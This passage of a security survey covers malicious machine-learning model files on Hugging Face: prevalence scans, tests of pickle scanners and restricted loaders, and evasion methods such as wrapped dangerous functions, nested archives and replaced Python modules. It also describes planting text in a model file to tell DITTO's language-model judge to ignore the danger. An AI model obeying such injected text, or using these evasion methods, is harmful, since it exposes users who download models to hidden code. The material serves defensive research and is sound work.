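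*Models Are Codes* reports 91 confirmed malicious models, 76 based on pickle and 15 on Keras, or about one in 7,800 repositories. An abstract of the paper in the conference programme gives 264 for what seems to be the same scan, which would still be only one in 2,700. The published paper's figure is the better one to use because it is broken down by format.

The raw findings show why the tracing and manual review mattered. MalHug found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickle-based models, and the researchers found no malicious ones among them. MalHug found only 27 uses of `exec` and 18 uses of functions that pass a command to the operating system.

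Other researchers load each model in a controlled environment and watch what the computer does. ModelTracer, an early tool of this kind, records the Python functions that run and the requests they make to the operating system. Its developers found 14 malicious models among 12,793, or about one in 910. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, report that 84% of the models ModelTracer flagged were harmless. If that share comes from the same scan, ModelTracer flagged about 88 models, including the 14 malicious ones.

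*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a newer tool, RE-MOAT, which compares a model's behaviour with what PyTorch or Keras normally does while loading. Its developers downloaded 40,162 repositories last updated in 2025 and switched off the libraries' safety features so that they would not block an attack. They could load 77,974 of the 88,789 model files. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of these, about one in 3,400, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. The developers had left out files that were larger than 16 GiB or needed extra software, and they did not test what the models did after loading.

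Ali and Case went further with their tool, ModelShield, which also runs each model on some input. They scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. Nineteen of the 41 acted only when the model ran, so a scan that checked only loading would have missed them. They described only two of the 41 as real-world malware: the fake Qwen2 model from March and test-lora-weights.

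They also scanned 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data-science site with its own model hub, and found nothing malicious. At Hugging Face's rate, they would have found about twelve on ModelScope and four on Kaggle. The difference probably isn't just chance, and one likely reason is that security researchers upload more of their tests to Hugging Face. The scan doesn't show that ModelScope is safe, since the attacker behind the October 2026 mining campaign had accounts there.

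Düzgün's November 2026 scan was by far the broadest, covering all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found the five malicious GGUF models from Mir2k and timdedid, or about one per 650,000 repositories.

| Scan | What it covered | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 12,793 models | 14 | 0.11%, or 1 in 910 |
| ModelShield (Ali and Case) | 105,000 new Hugging Face models, spring 2026 | 41 | 0.039%, or 1 in 2,600 |
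| RE-MOAT (*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*) | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 | 0.029%, or 1 in 3,400 |
| MalHug (Zhao and colleagues) | 705,991 repositories, mid-2024 | 91 | 0.013%, or 1 in 7,800 |
| Malspark (Düzgün) | 3,273,389 repositories, searched for malicious GGUF models | 5 | 0.00015%, or 1 in 650,000 |

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

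ModelTracer's rate is about 700 times Malspark's, partly because Malspark's rate is five GGUF models divided by all repositories on the hub, most of which have no GGUF file. The gap therefore doesn't show that malicious models became 700 times rarer, or that GGUF is 700 times safer than pickle. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* puts the number of public GGUF files in the hundreds of thousands. If, for illustration, 300,000 repositories contained one, the rate would be one in 60,000. MalHug's rate also depends on the denominator. Leaving out the empty repositories raises it to one in 6,300, and dividing the 76 pickle cases by the roughly 363,000 pickle-based models raises it to one in 4,800.

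The researchers also defined "malicious" differently. MalHug's 91 include proofs of concept, which show that an attack would work but do no harm. ModelShield reports a model only if it detects harmful behavior, so it ignores a pickle that merely prints a message. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) uses a much wider definition, and the company's scanner flags any ability to run arbitrary code, whatever the intent. By April 2025 it had flagged 51,700 models across 1.41 million repositories, or about 3.7%. That is nearly 300 times the rate MalHug found on the same hub less than a year earlier, and it would be badly misleading as an estimate of attacks.

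The timing of a scan also affects its results. Düzgün counted what was online on 26 November 2026, so the total leaves out anything Hugging Face had already removed, such as the AI agent's fake Llama model. Mir2k added the malicious chat templates that same day, so a search for poisoned templates one day earlier would have missed both of Mir2k's models, though the trojan was already attached to them. Ali and Case looked only at recent uploads, which users had had little time to report and the hub little time to remove, so they would probably find a higher rate than a scan of the whole hub would.

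One busy uploader can change a rate by a lot. The star23 account uploaded 10 of the 91 malicious models that MalHug found. If the October mining campaign's 31 repositories had appeared during the six weeks that Ali and Case studied, and their tool had caught them all, their count would have risen from 41 to 72. These counts depend more on what a few people did in a given period than on a steady background level of danger.

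Each tool finds only what it scans for. MalHug checks model files and dataset loading scripts, so it would not have checked the fake Privacy Filter's `loader.py`. Malspark's five models don't indicate how many malicious pickles were on the hub that day.

A scanner can miss even the kind of attack it is built to detect. To check what ModelShield missed, Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of the models in their sample. The scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious, of which ModelShield had found five. Two of the other three crashed before their code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it. If ModelShield missed the same share of the whole sample, the true number of malicious models would be about 66 instead of 41. Eight cases are too few to make that estimate reliable, but they suggest treating all these counts as minimums for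 the kind of attack each team looked for.

The rates from the three scans that monitored models as they loaded or ran differ by no more than a factor of four, and MalHug's rate is not much lower. A reasonable range for malicious code in pickle and Keras files, including researchers' tests, seems to be one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The rate for code that criminals intend to use is probably much lower. Ali and Case's two examples of real-world malware give a rate of one in 52,500.

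### What a low rate means for an organization

Suppose an organization imports ten popular models chosen at random from the survey by Qin and colleagues. The chance that at least one repository contains a pickle file is about 62%. The chance that at least one model is malicious is about 0.4% at the rate Ali and Case found among new uploads, and it should be lower for models from established publishers. The organization will probably have to decide how to handle pickle files long before it encounters an attack. Ten models are also few enough for its staff to check every publisher and file format by hand.

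People who download models should check who published them, because popularity is easy to fake. The malicious repository that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 was among the most popular on the hub. A low rate of malicious repositories is also not very reassuring, because an attacker who took over one trusted publisher's account could reach millions of users while adding only one repository to the count. Zhao and colleagues describe how an attacker could do this by using a leaked access key or by registering a name that a respected organization had abandoned.

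Small risks add up when an organization lets staff download whatever they like. A random sample of 1,000 new Hugging Face uploads would have about a 32% chance of including at least one malicious model at Ali and Case's overall rate, and about a 2% chance of including real-world malware. Staff could face a risk well above the average because they don't choose at random, but search for names that attackers copy, such as Qwen2 or DeepSeek.

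In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source software for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged. They found that more than 5,000 projects named at least one of these models in their code, and that 3,757 of the models (22.1%) appeared in at least one project. Most of these models are probably not malicious, given how broadly Protect AI flags files, but the developers did not seem to be checking. In the recurring patterns they extracted from 1,156 Python files, Nguyen and colleagues found no code that verified where a model came from or cleaned it before use.

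One flagged model, a text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 projects. Other developers had trained 24 new models from it, some of which kept the risky file format, and five projects had packaged it into ready-to-run software images. If a model like that turned out to be malicious, an organization that had used it would have to delete the original download and find every program, software image and new model its staff had built from it.

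## Controlled tests of model-file scanners

An organization that cannot check every file by hand can run a model-file scanner, which inspects a file for dangerous instructions, usually without loading it. Researchers test scanners on files whose contents they already know, and count the malicious files that a scanner passes and the harmless files that it flags. The free scanners in common use catch most attacks that were public when their developers last updated them, but two of them missed every file in one large test of new attacks. Some tools flag a quarter or more of harmless files. A scanner called DITTO, published in October 2026, made far fewer mistakes in its developers' own tests.

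### How scanners decide

Most scanners read the pickle stream without running it, identify the functions and classes it would import, and check their names against a list.

ModelScan, a free tool from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a deny-list of functions known to be dangerous. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the tool reads a file's bytes as if they were text, looks for signs of unsafe code and ranks each finding from low to critical. It also handles TensorFlow and Keras files. A deny-list produces few false alarms but misses dangerous functions that are not on it.

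Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, uses an allow-list and flags any import that is not on it. The company's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that nobody could list every dangerous function in every Python library. Trail of Bits collected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories, found that most used the same few imports, and put the harmless ones on an allow-list for machine learning. A listed import must not be able to run code, read or change parts of an object, fetch other Python objects or start another round of deserialization. This approach should stop functions that nobody has yet recognized as dangerous, but it also flags harmless models that use unlisted imports.

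PickleScan uses both an allowlist and a denylist. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that if a function is on neither list, the version on Hugging Face shows users the import and leaves them to judge it. They doubt that this works, because most users lack the expertise.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes ModelTracer, which keeps two logs while a file loads. One comes from Python's own tracing feature. The other comes from the Linux tool strace, which also records operating-system requests from compiled code that Python cannot trace. The researchers then search the logs for suspicious events, such as a new network connection or a new program starting. This can expose an attack regardless of what its functions are called. However, the malicious code runs during the test, so the test needs an isolated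 machine. Code that waits or that recognizes a test machine may also do nothing suspicious during the trace.

JFrog's commercial scanner first finds code that would run automatically when a model is loaded, then uses a second system to judge whether that code is malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes the second step only in general terms, so outsiders can evaluate it only by its results.

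General antivirus software mostly looks for known malware, and for a long time it ignored pickle. Cisco, which develops the free antivirus program ClamAV, has since added detection of dangerous pickle content in PyTorch and plain pickle files, although Hugging Face still warns on its pickle scanning page that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. The improvement seems modest so far. Pradhan and colleagues list Hugging Face's scan results for four demonstration attacks, three of them from earlier research, and ClamAV flagged none. VirusTotal, which scans each file with many antivirus engines, flagged one of the four, and only one of its 77 engines detected it.

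### What Hugging Face does with the results

Hugging Face scans every file each time someone uploads or changes it, according to its *Malware Scanning*. In June 2026, *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* listed ClamAV, VirusTotal, a scan of pickle imports, and tools from Protect AI and JFrog among the site's scanners. The pickle scan is a version of PickleScan, a public tool to which Hugging Face contributed its work on a similar tool it had built for its own use. Since October 2025, users have also been able to see VirusTotal's verdict when they browse a file (VirusTotal, 2025).

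These scans label files but do not block them. If a scanner finds a file unsafe, the hub shows a warning and advises the repository's owner to remove the file. The documentation does not mention any automatic block on downloads, and Trail of Bits describes the result as a little tag beside the file. In the known cases, Hugging Face disabled malicious repositories after someone reported them. An organization that wants to stop flagged files therefore has to block them itself.

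The absence of a warning is also weak evidence that a file is safe. A file with no label may not have been scanned yet, or the scan may have failed. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports tests with models uploaded to the hub. Two of the malicious ones used Skops, a format for sharing models built with the scikit-learn library. The hub labelled both "Safe", although none of its scanners supported Skops. PickleScan also classified a malicious pickle among the test files as "not a pickle". JFrog's scanner marked harmless Keras models as unsafe because they contained custom code in Lambda layers.

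Running the scanners locally can avoid part of this problem. PickleScan's PyPI download page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists separate result codes for a clean file, a malicious file and a failed scan. ModelScan has a further code for files it does not support. An organization can therefore set its import process to reject any file that does not get a clean result, including one whose scan fails. Hugging Face tells users that its pickle scan "is not 100% foolproof" and that they are still responsible for checking files.

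### Incomplete lists and misread files

Liu and colleagues carried out the most systematic search for gaps in pickle scanners. Their system, PickleCloak, looks for dangerous functions missing from a scanner's list and for cases where the scanner reads a file differently from the library that later loads it.

To find missing functions, the team searched Python's built-in libraries and three popular packages for functions that pass their input to something dangerous. A well-known dangerous function is often wrapped inside an obscure one with a harmless name, and a pickle that calls the wrapper has the same effect. Automatic analysis traced how data moves through each function, and a language model wrote test files for the promising ones. This produced 104 working cases, and the researchers found 29 more by hand. Some of the 133 functions could run any code, while others could only read or write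 files, connect to a network or help another function.

The team tested all 133 on PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's version of PickleScan and Protect AI's online scanner. Protect AI's scanner did best but still missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all.

The scanners also missed many of the ways that libraries load model files. A model file can be compressed or be an archive inside another archive, and libraries accept many such arrangements because old models use them. The researchers found 22 ways that five common libraries reach a pickle stream. Nineteen of these got past all four scanners, even though the test files used one of the best-known dangerous functions. The researchers also found nine kinds of irregular file that could make a scanner stop with an error, as the nullifAI models had, and seven of these got past every scanner.

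Protect AI has since closed some of these gaps by upgrading its scanner, and Keras by changing how it loads one kind of nested file. The team behind TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models, declined to close one route because it considered the route an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one route in its NeMo library but postponed fixing another for a year, because closing it would have made the software unusable. Scanners therefore have to cover loading methods that the libraries' developers don't plan to remove.

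Deny-lists need constant updates for the same reason. GitLab's *Picklescan Bypasses Unsafe Globals Check* (2025) reports that PickleScan's developers had to add another missing function to their list in December 2025. An allow-list avoids these updates, but the software that applies it can also have bugs. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2150* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in Fickling versions up to 0.1.11. One check marked every import as already reported, so the allow-list check that followed skipped them all.

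### When a trusted name leads to untrusted code

A pickle refers to functions only by name, so scanners that check those names are reliable only if the code installed under a familiar name is the usual code. In July 2026, Pradhan and colleagues built three attacks on this assumption, which they called ShadowPickle.

All three versions depend on extra software on the victim's computer. In one, the pickle calls a little-known public package that can run commands and that the victim must have installed. In another, it calls a Python module that comes with the model, which the victim must download and put where Python will find it. Both versions also require the victim to turn off PyTorch's restricted loader. The strongest version replaces a standard Python module with an altered copy, so that the pickle contains only names that scanners and restricted loaders accept. The victim must install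 the attacker's package first, but the restricted loader can stay on.

A model's instructions could ask users to install extra packages or use an unrestricted loader, as an attacker would want, and some harmless models do need these things. Such requests are not routine for language models, however. Pradhan and colleagues found only 31 files listing packages to install among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. Installing a stranger's package is also dangerous in itself, because the package can run code even without a model. An organization that loads models only in a Python installation it has built from approved packages would block the strongest version of the attack without relying on the scanner.

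The researchers inserted each attack into 1,000 harmless models and ran five tools on the resulting models. One was PyTorch's restricted loader, which refuses files in a similar way to a scanner but is not one.

| Tool | Little-known package, flagged of 1,000 | Accompanying module, flagged of 1,000 | Replaced module, flagged of 1,000 | Harmless files flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
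| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure is that the strongest version evaded scanners 63% of the time. This is an average over the five tools in the table, which together flagged 1,860 of 5,000 attempts. The average describes none of them well, since two tools missed every attempt and Fickling caught them all. Fickling's perfect score is weak evidence that it can identify malicious files, because it also flagged 94% of the harmless ones.

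The paper also claims success against ten scanners and four model hubs. The other five scanners are the ones on Hugging Face, which the researchers tested with a handful of uploads to avoid putting thousands of malicious files on a public site. None of the five flagged the version with the replaced module, but the hub's pickle scan marked the other two versions as suspicious. Of the other three hubs, OpenCSG has a scanner but did not scan the upload, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models, so the attack tested only Hugging Face's defences.

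PickleScan's zero in the last column is misleading. The researchers chose popular text-generation models and checked that Hugging Face's scanners, which include a version of PickleScan, had not flagged them as unsafe. The test could therefore hardly reveal PickleScan's false alarms.

Pradhan and colleagues propose checking whether the Python installation has been altered before trusting a name on a list. They added such a check to Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader, and both became more accurate.

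### How DITTO works

Qin and colleagues designed DITTO to deal with misread files and the weakness of judging a function by its name. It works in four stages.

DITTO first opens the file with the library that would normally load the model. The library unpacks any archives and finds the pickle stream, and DITTO intercepts the stream just before it would run. The scanner therefore does not need its own rules for finding pickle streams, a step the older tools often got wrong.

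DITTO then works through the stream in a simulated pickle machine. It carries out routine steps, such as building a list, but skips risky imports, calls and changes. In place of each skipped step's result, it puts a placeholder on the stack, labeled with the operation and inputs that would have produced that result. Later steps that use the placeholder add to this record, which traces what the file would have done with each risky function.

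A full trace averages almost 3,000 steps, most of them ordinary work on the weights. DITTO therefore follows the inputs of each risky step backwards, keeps everything that contributed to it, and discards the rest. This shortens the average trace by 86.5%. For one malicious model, it reduced 258 steps to two, which showed the file passing text to a function that runs it as code.

In DITTO's last stage, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default) uses the shortened trace to classify the file as either rebuilding a model or doing something else. It must also explain its verdict, so a human reviewer gets the relevant steps and a reason instead of only a function's name.

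All three older scanners flag harmless image-detection models that need the function `getattr`. DITTO helps here because it can detect that the function only fetches part of the model and that nothing accesses files, the network or other programs.

### What the DITTO study found

Qin and colleagues first tested the older scanners on 706 harmless files from their survey of popular repositories and nine malicious files they had made. PickleScan scanned 697 of the harmless files and wrongly flagged 177 of them (25.4%). ModelScan scanned only about 70% of the 715 files and flagged 4.2% of the harmless ones it scanned. Fickling scanned 98.3% and flagged 99.6% of the harmless ones.

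The main test added files from earlier studies, for a total of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The researchers named this collection PickleBench. Pradhan and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated benchmark of ShadowPickle files, so a "PickleBench" score is ambiguous without the name of the study.

| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
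|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

F1 combines the proportion of flagged files that are malicious with the proportion of malicious files that the scanner flags. A scanner that makes no mistakes has an F1 of 1. DITTO's figures are averages over three runs because its language model does not always give the same answer.

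The error rates in the table count only files that a scanner managed to read, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they were. ModelScan missed seven malicious files, or 8.4% of those it read, so it must have read about 83 of the 92. If the unread files count as failures, it caught about 76, or 83%. PickleScan's 0% also leaves out seven malicious files with unusual packaging that it could not scan. An unread malicious file is a danger if the user loads it anyway, but only an inconvenience if nobody may load a file after a failed scan.

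PickleScan's results here differ sharply from those in the ShadowPickle study, where it flagged nothing. The choice of harmless files explains part of the difference. The teams also seem to have treated warnings about unfamiliar imports differently, which can make the same tool look strict or lax. Qin and colleagues counted PickleScan as detecting two attacks when it had only warned about an unfamiliar import. In the ShadowPickle study, the free version raised no alarm over unfamiliar imports, while the hub's version marked them as suspicious.

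In a test by its developer, Trail of Bits, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the harmless ones. Qin and colleagues trace the false alarms in their test to a default list that permits only a few of Python's built-in functions, so the two teams were probably testing different lists. An organization that uses Fickling's default settings should not expect the accuracy Trail of Bits reported.

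DITTO produced 20 false alarms over the three runs. In seven cases, the language model's output correctly explained why the file was harmless but still labeled it malicious. In the other 13, the trace contained too little information for the model to classify the file with certainty.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses as the judge. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small and older OpenAI model, it raised only three false alarms but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those 24 were harmless demonstrations, such as files that ran a command to print a message, so someone looking only for real attacks might not count them as errors. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. An organization would need to test the exact combination of scanner and language model it planned to use, and repeat the test whenever the language model changed.

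DITTO also checks only pickle streams, so it would not examine the Python scripts and chat templates that attackers used in the largest campaigns of 2026.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an organization scans 10,000 pickle files, 10 of them malicious, and its scanner catches all 10. At PickleScan's false-positive rate in the first test, 25.1%, the scanner would also flag about 2,507 of the 9,990 harmless files. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, it would flag about 70.

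A reviewer would find one malicious file for every 252 alarms at the higher rate and one for every eight at the lower rate. If each alarm took 15 minutes to check, reviewing the first scanner's alarms would take about 630 hours, or nearly 16 weeks for one person, compared with 20 hours for the second. DITTO is about 20 times slower per file than PickleScan, but it would scan all 10,000 files in less than 12 hours of computer time.

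The example also shows why DITTO's F1 of 0.966 would not hold in everyday use. About 9% of the files in the benchmark are malicious, compared with only 0.1% in the example, which is near the top of the range that hub-wide scans suggest. At that rate, DITTO's F1 would fall to about 0.22 with no change in its error rates, because even a few false alarms per thousand harmless files would make up most of the alarms.

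The estimate of 2,507 false alarms is probably too high for a typical set of files. The 706 harmless files in the first test included 21 that the researchers had chosen because Hugging Face labelled them unsafe, and PickleScan flagged all 21. Its false-positive rate on the other 685 was 22.8%, which would give about 2,280 false alarms. False alarms also come in groups. Most of the 21 files were versions of the same family of image-detection models, so a reviewer who understood one could clear the others quickly. But if reviewers approve a whole family by habit, an attacker could get a malicious file approved by making it look like part of that family.

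Results on real uploads were similar. When Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 recent models, only about one in 71 flagged models was malicious. The scanners raised fewer alarms than in the example, partly because many models on the hub contain no pickle.

Reviewing an alarm takes skill as well as time. PickleScan and ModelScan report the name of the suspicious function but not what the file does with it, so the reviewer has to read the opcodes. Liu and colleagues point out that many of the dangerous functions they discovered have innocent-looking names. They also expect a "cry wolf" effect, in which users who have seen many harmless warnings stop reading them. An attack can then succeed even when the scanner has a 0% miss rate, because the user dismisses the alarm.

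The burden is much smaller for an organization that imports few models. On ten pickle files, PickleScan would raise two or three false alarms and DITTO most likely none, and a trained employee could inspect all ten anyway. But popular repositories that use pickle contain about ten pickle files each, so ten models can easily include a hundred files.

### Whether test results predict performance on new attacks

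False-positive rates should carry over to new files better than miss rates do. Next year's harmless files will probably resemble this year's, apart from changes in the libraries they use, because their publishers are not trying to set off alarms. Attackers try to avoid detection, and because PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are free, they can run these scanners on a malicious file and keep changing it until none of them flags it.

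In the ShadowPickle study, Pradhan and colleagues also ran the same five tools on 85 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues had collected from Hugging Face in 2024. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of these models but none of the 3,000 new files. A buyer who had seen only the first result would have thought that both tools catch nearly all malicious models.

Scanners can still miss an attack months after it is published. The study also included 57 files based on the functions that Liu and colleagues had published 11 months earlier. PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none, while Fickling and PyTorch's restricted loader caught all 57.

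DITTO got its perfect detection score on a benchmark that its developers assembled. They created nine of the 92 malicious files themselves, and they had designed DITTO to handle exactly those attacks. The other 83 came from earlier studies, so detecting them shows that DITTO can recognize known kinds of attack. Even if the 92 files were a random sample of future attacks, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. They are not a random sample, so the true rate could be higher.

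DITTO should still stay effective longer than a deny-list. Dangerous functions do not have to be known in advance, because DITTO examines what the file does with any function outside a short list. It also opens files with the library's own method, so it should handle new kinds of packaging as long as the user names the right library. The developers also checked labels by hand and removed one supposedly malicious file from the collection after finding it harmless.

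The benchmark barely tests the weak points that an attacker who studied DITTO would look for. DITTO treats everything on PyTorch's list of permitted functions as routine and assumes that nobody has tampered with the user's computer. ShadowPickle's strongest version puts altered code behind one of those permitted names, so DITTO would probably discard the only evidence of the attack, though Qin and colleagues did not test this.

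DITTO's imitation of the pickle machine could also behave differently from the real one. Versions of the machine do not always behave the same way, and *PickleFuzzer* (2026) describes a program that searches for differences so that researchers can check whether an attacker could use them against scanners. Unless the user specifies a loading method, DITTO chooses one based on the file's extension, which can be wrong.

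An attacker could also target the language model by putting text in the file that tells it to ignore the danger. Qin and colleagues tried this by hiding a malicious command and a misleading comment among more than 800 harmless steps, and DITTO still caught the command. They describe the test as preliminary and accept that an attack designed for a particular language model might succeed.

The only published results for DITTO seem to be its developers' own. A test would be more convincing if a separate team wrote new attacks against a fixed version of DITTO, as Liu and colleagues did with the older scanners.

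## Controlled tests of restricted loading and file rebuilding

An attacker can keep changing a malicious file until a scanner classifies it as safe. A restricted loader starts to rebuild the model and stops if loading the file requires a function outside a fixed list. It doesn't need to determine whether the file is malicious, so it can block an attack that nobody has seen before. In a test on 336 model files, two restricted loaders stopped every malicious file, but one also rejected a fifth of the harmless models and the other more than a third. People who need a rejected model may switch the protection off. Another approach, content disarm and reconstruction, opens every file under similar restrictions and writes the weights to a new file.

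### How PyTorch's weights-only loader works

PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler ("unpickling" means loading a pickle), has its own version of the pickle machine. The developer mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change* that this version imports nothing while it loads a file and calls only listed functions and classes, whereas Python's version imports whatever a file names. The list in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py* includes the functions that rebuild tensors, the class for a model's trainable parameters and two of Python's standard containers.

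Hugging Face's demonstration file, which prints a message during loading, would fail at its first opcode under the weights-only loader. That opcode refers to `exec`, which isn't on the loader's list of allowed names, so the loader stops with an error before it reaches the REDUCE opcode that would have run the command.

A short list is enough for many models because of how their developers save them. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* recommends saving a state dict, a dictionary that pairs the name of each part of the model with its numbers. The recipient creates an empty model from the library's code and fills in the numbers. Some developers save the whole model object instead, and the loader rejects these files because they name the classes that make up the model.

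The restricted loader was optional at first. The developers made it the default in test builds in November 2024, then for everyone in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). In their November notice, they mentioned an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance who had attacked the training of large models, partly by inserting code into saved model files. Restricted loading can therefore also protect an organization from attacks by its own staff.

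A program can override the default and load files without the restriction. An administrator can prevent this by setting an environment variable that forces the restriction on every call to PyTorch's loading function. An agency could use this variable to protect software it did not write, although any program that depends on unrestricted loading would stop working.

### What users do after a refusal

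When the loader refuses a file, its error message gives two ways to continue. The user can load the file without the restriction, which the message warns may run arbitrary code, or add the missing function to the list of allowed functions. In the PyTorch forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, the missing function was one that rebuilds arrays from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work.

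Approving one function is safer than switching off the restriction because everything else stays blocked. But the user has to decide whether an unfamiliar function is safe, and scanner warnings pose the same difficulty. PyTorch has a tool that lists the unapproved functions in a file, but it doesn't run the file, so it can miss types that appear only during loading. With some NumPy data, a user can approve everything on the tool's list and still get an error. Switching off the restriction takes one setting and usually works the first time.

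PyTorch's advice is hard to apply to a downloaded model because users must already know whether to trust the publisher. Its developers recommend unrestricted loading for old files that contain a whole model object. Yet PyTorch's *torch.load*, the manual page for the loading function, tells users never to load data from an untrusted source, even though restricted loading is now the default.

Sometimes a library's maintainers turn the restriction off for the user. The loading function in flair, a library for analysing text, does this because flair models need functions that PyTorch's list leaves out. Kellas and colleagues examined a flair model that finds names in English text and had more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's pickle scan marked some of the model's imports as suspicious. They concluded that the model was harmless only after reviewing its operations by hand and reading flair's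 source code. An ordinary user would see no error message and might not know that the restriction was off.

Kellas and colleagues tested how often the weights-only loader's default list of permitted functions is too short. They took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 repositories that offered models only as pickle files, and could analyse 1,426 of them. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader does not permit. People had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. At a rate of 15.4%, an organization that imported ten pickle-only repositories at random would have about an 81% chance of the loader refusing at least one model.

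### PickleBall's separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall, published in August 2025, to reduce these refusals. For each type of model, it builds a separate list of allowed functions from the source code of the library that made the model. A harmless file should need only the functions that rebuild its model, while an attacker's payload adds calls unrelated to that rebuilding.

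PickleBall starts with the class that defines the model. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns and examines the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for every class it discovers. This produces a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries, respectively.

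Python programs often don't declare types, so the analysis can miss something that a model needs. When a file contains an unlisted import, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and keeps loading. It raises an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder. Twelve flair models contained leftover training records that the analysis had missed, but the models loaded and worked because nothing used those records.

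The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious files. Other teams had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the remaining two to evade scanners. PickleBall and the weights-only loader stopped all 84, while the scanner ModelScan missed nine and ModelTracer missed 40. The two loaders accepted different numbers of harmless models.

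| Library | Harmless models tested | Loaded by the weights-only loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

The comparison slightly favours the weights-only loader, which passed if it loaded a model. Models loaded with PickleBall also had to give the same answer on a test input as they did with the unrestricted loader. PickleBall's two MeloTTS failures happened after loading, when the models opened a second pickle file that called a forbidden function.

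A perfect score on known attacks is stronger evidence of security for a restricted loader than for a deny-list scanner, because an attacker must build an attack from permitted functions instead of finding a dangerous one that is unlisted. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall but leave open whether one is possible. PickleBall permits at least 767 imports for every library, which gives an attacker more to work with than PyTorch's short list does.

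PickleBall is not yet easy to adopt. Its analysis software could not read some newer Python syntax, and the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand. Analysing a library takes a median of 14 seconds and has to be repeated only when the library changes. The researchers measured a median slowdown of 1.75% in loading, but their baseline was a version of the pickle machine written in Python. The optimized C version is faster, so the slowdown in practice may be larger.

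### Why the refused fifth matters

PickleBall refused to load 51 harmless models, 44 of them from the two YOLO object-detection libraries. It refused seven of the other 189 models, or 3.7%, so a team that works with text would rarely notice the problem. Of the 51 YOLOv11 models tested, PickleBall refused 36 and PyTorch's default loader refused all 51. These models had about 38 million downloads in March 2025, so they have many users.

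The YOLO failures occur because the files refer to some classes by their full names and to others by shortened names, while PickleBall's list has only the full names. Better engineering could probably fix much of this. Until then, a user who wants one of these models has to approve functions by hand, find a version in another format or load the file without protection.

An attacker can take advantage of this by publishing a fake YOLO model with instructions to switch off the restriction. The instructions would look routine because genuine YOLO models often need the same step, whereas they would look odd on the page of a model that normally loads without trouble. An organization that grants exceptions for a whole family of models would therefore remove its protection where malicious instructions are hardest to recognize.

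The weights-only loader's 37.7% refusal rate in this test cannot be generalized to the whole hub, because Kellas and colleagues deliberately chose libraries with their own model classes, and all 95 refusals came from four of those libraries. The survey's 15.4% is the better guide to popular pickle-only repositories, though it counts a repository even if only one of its files would fail.

### Flaws in the restricted loader

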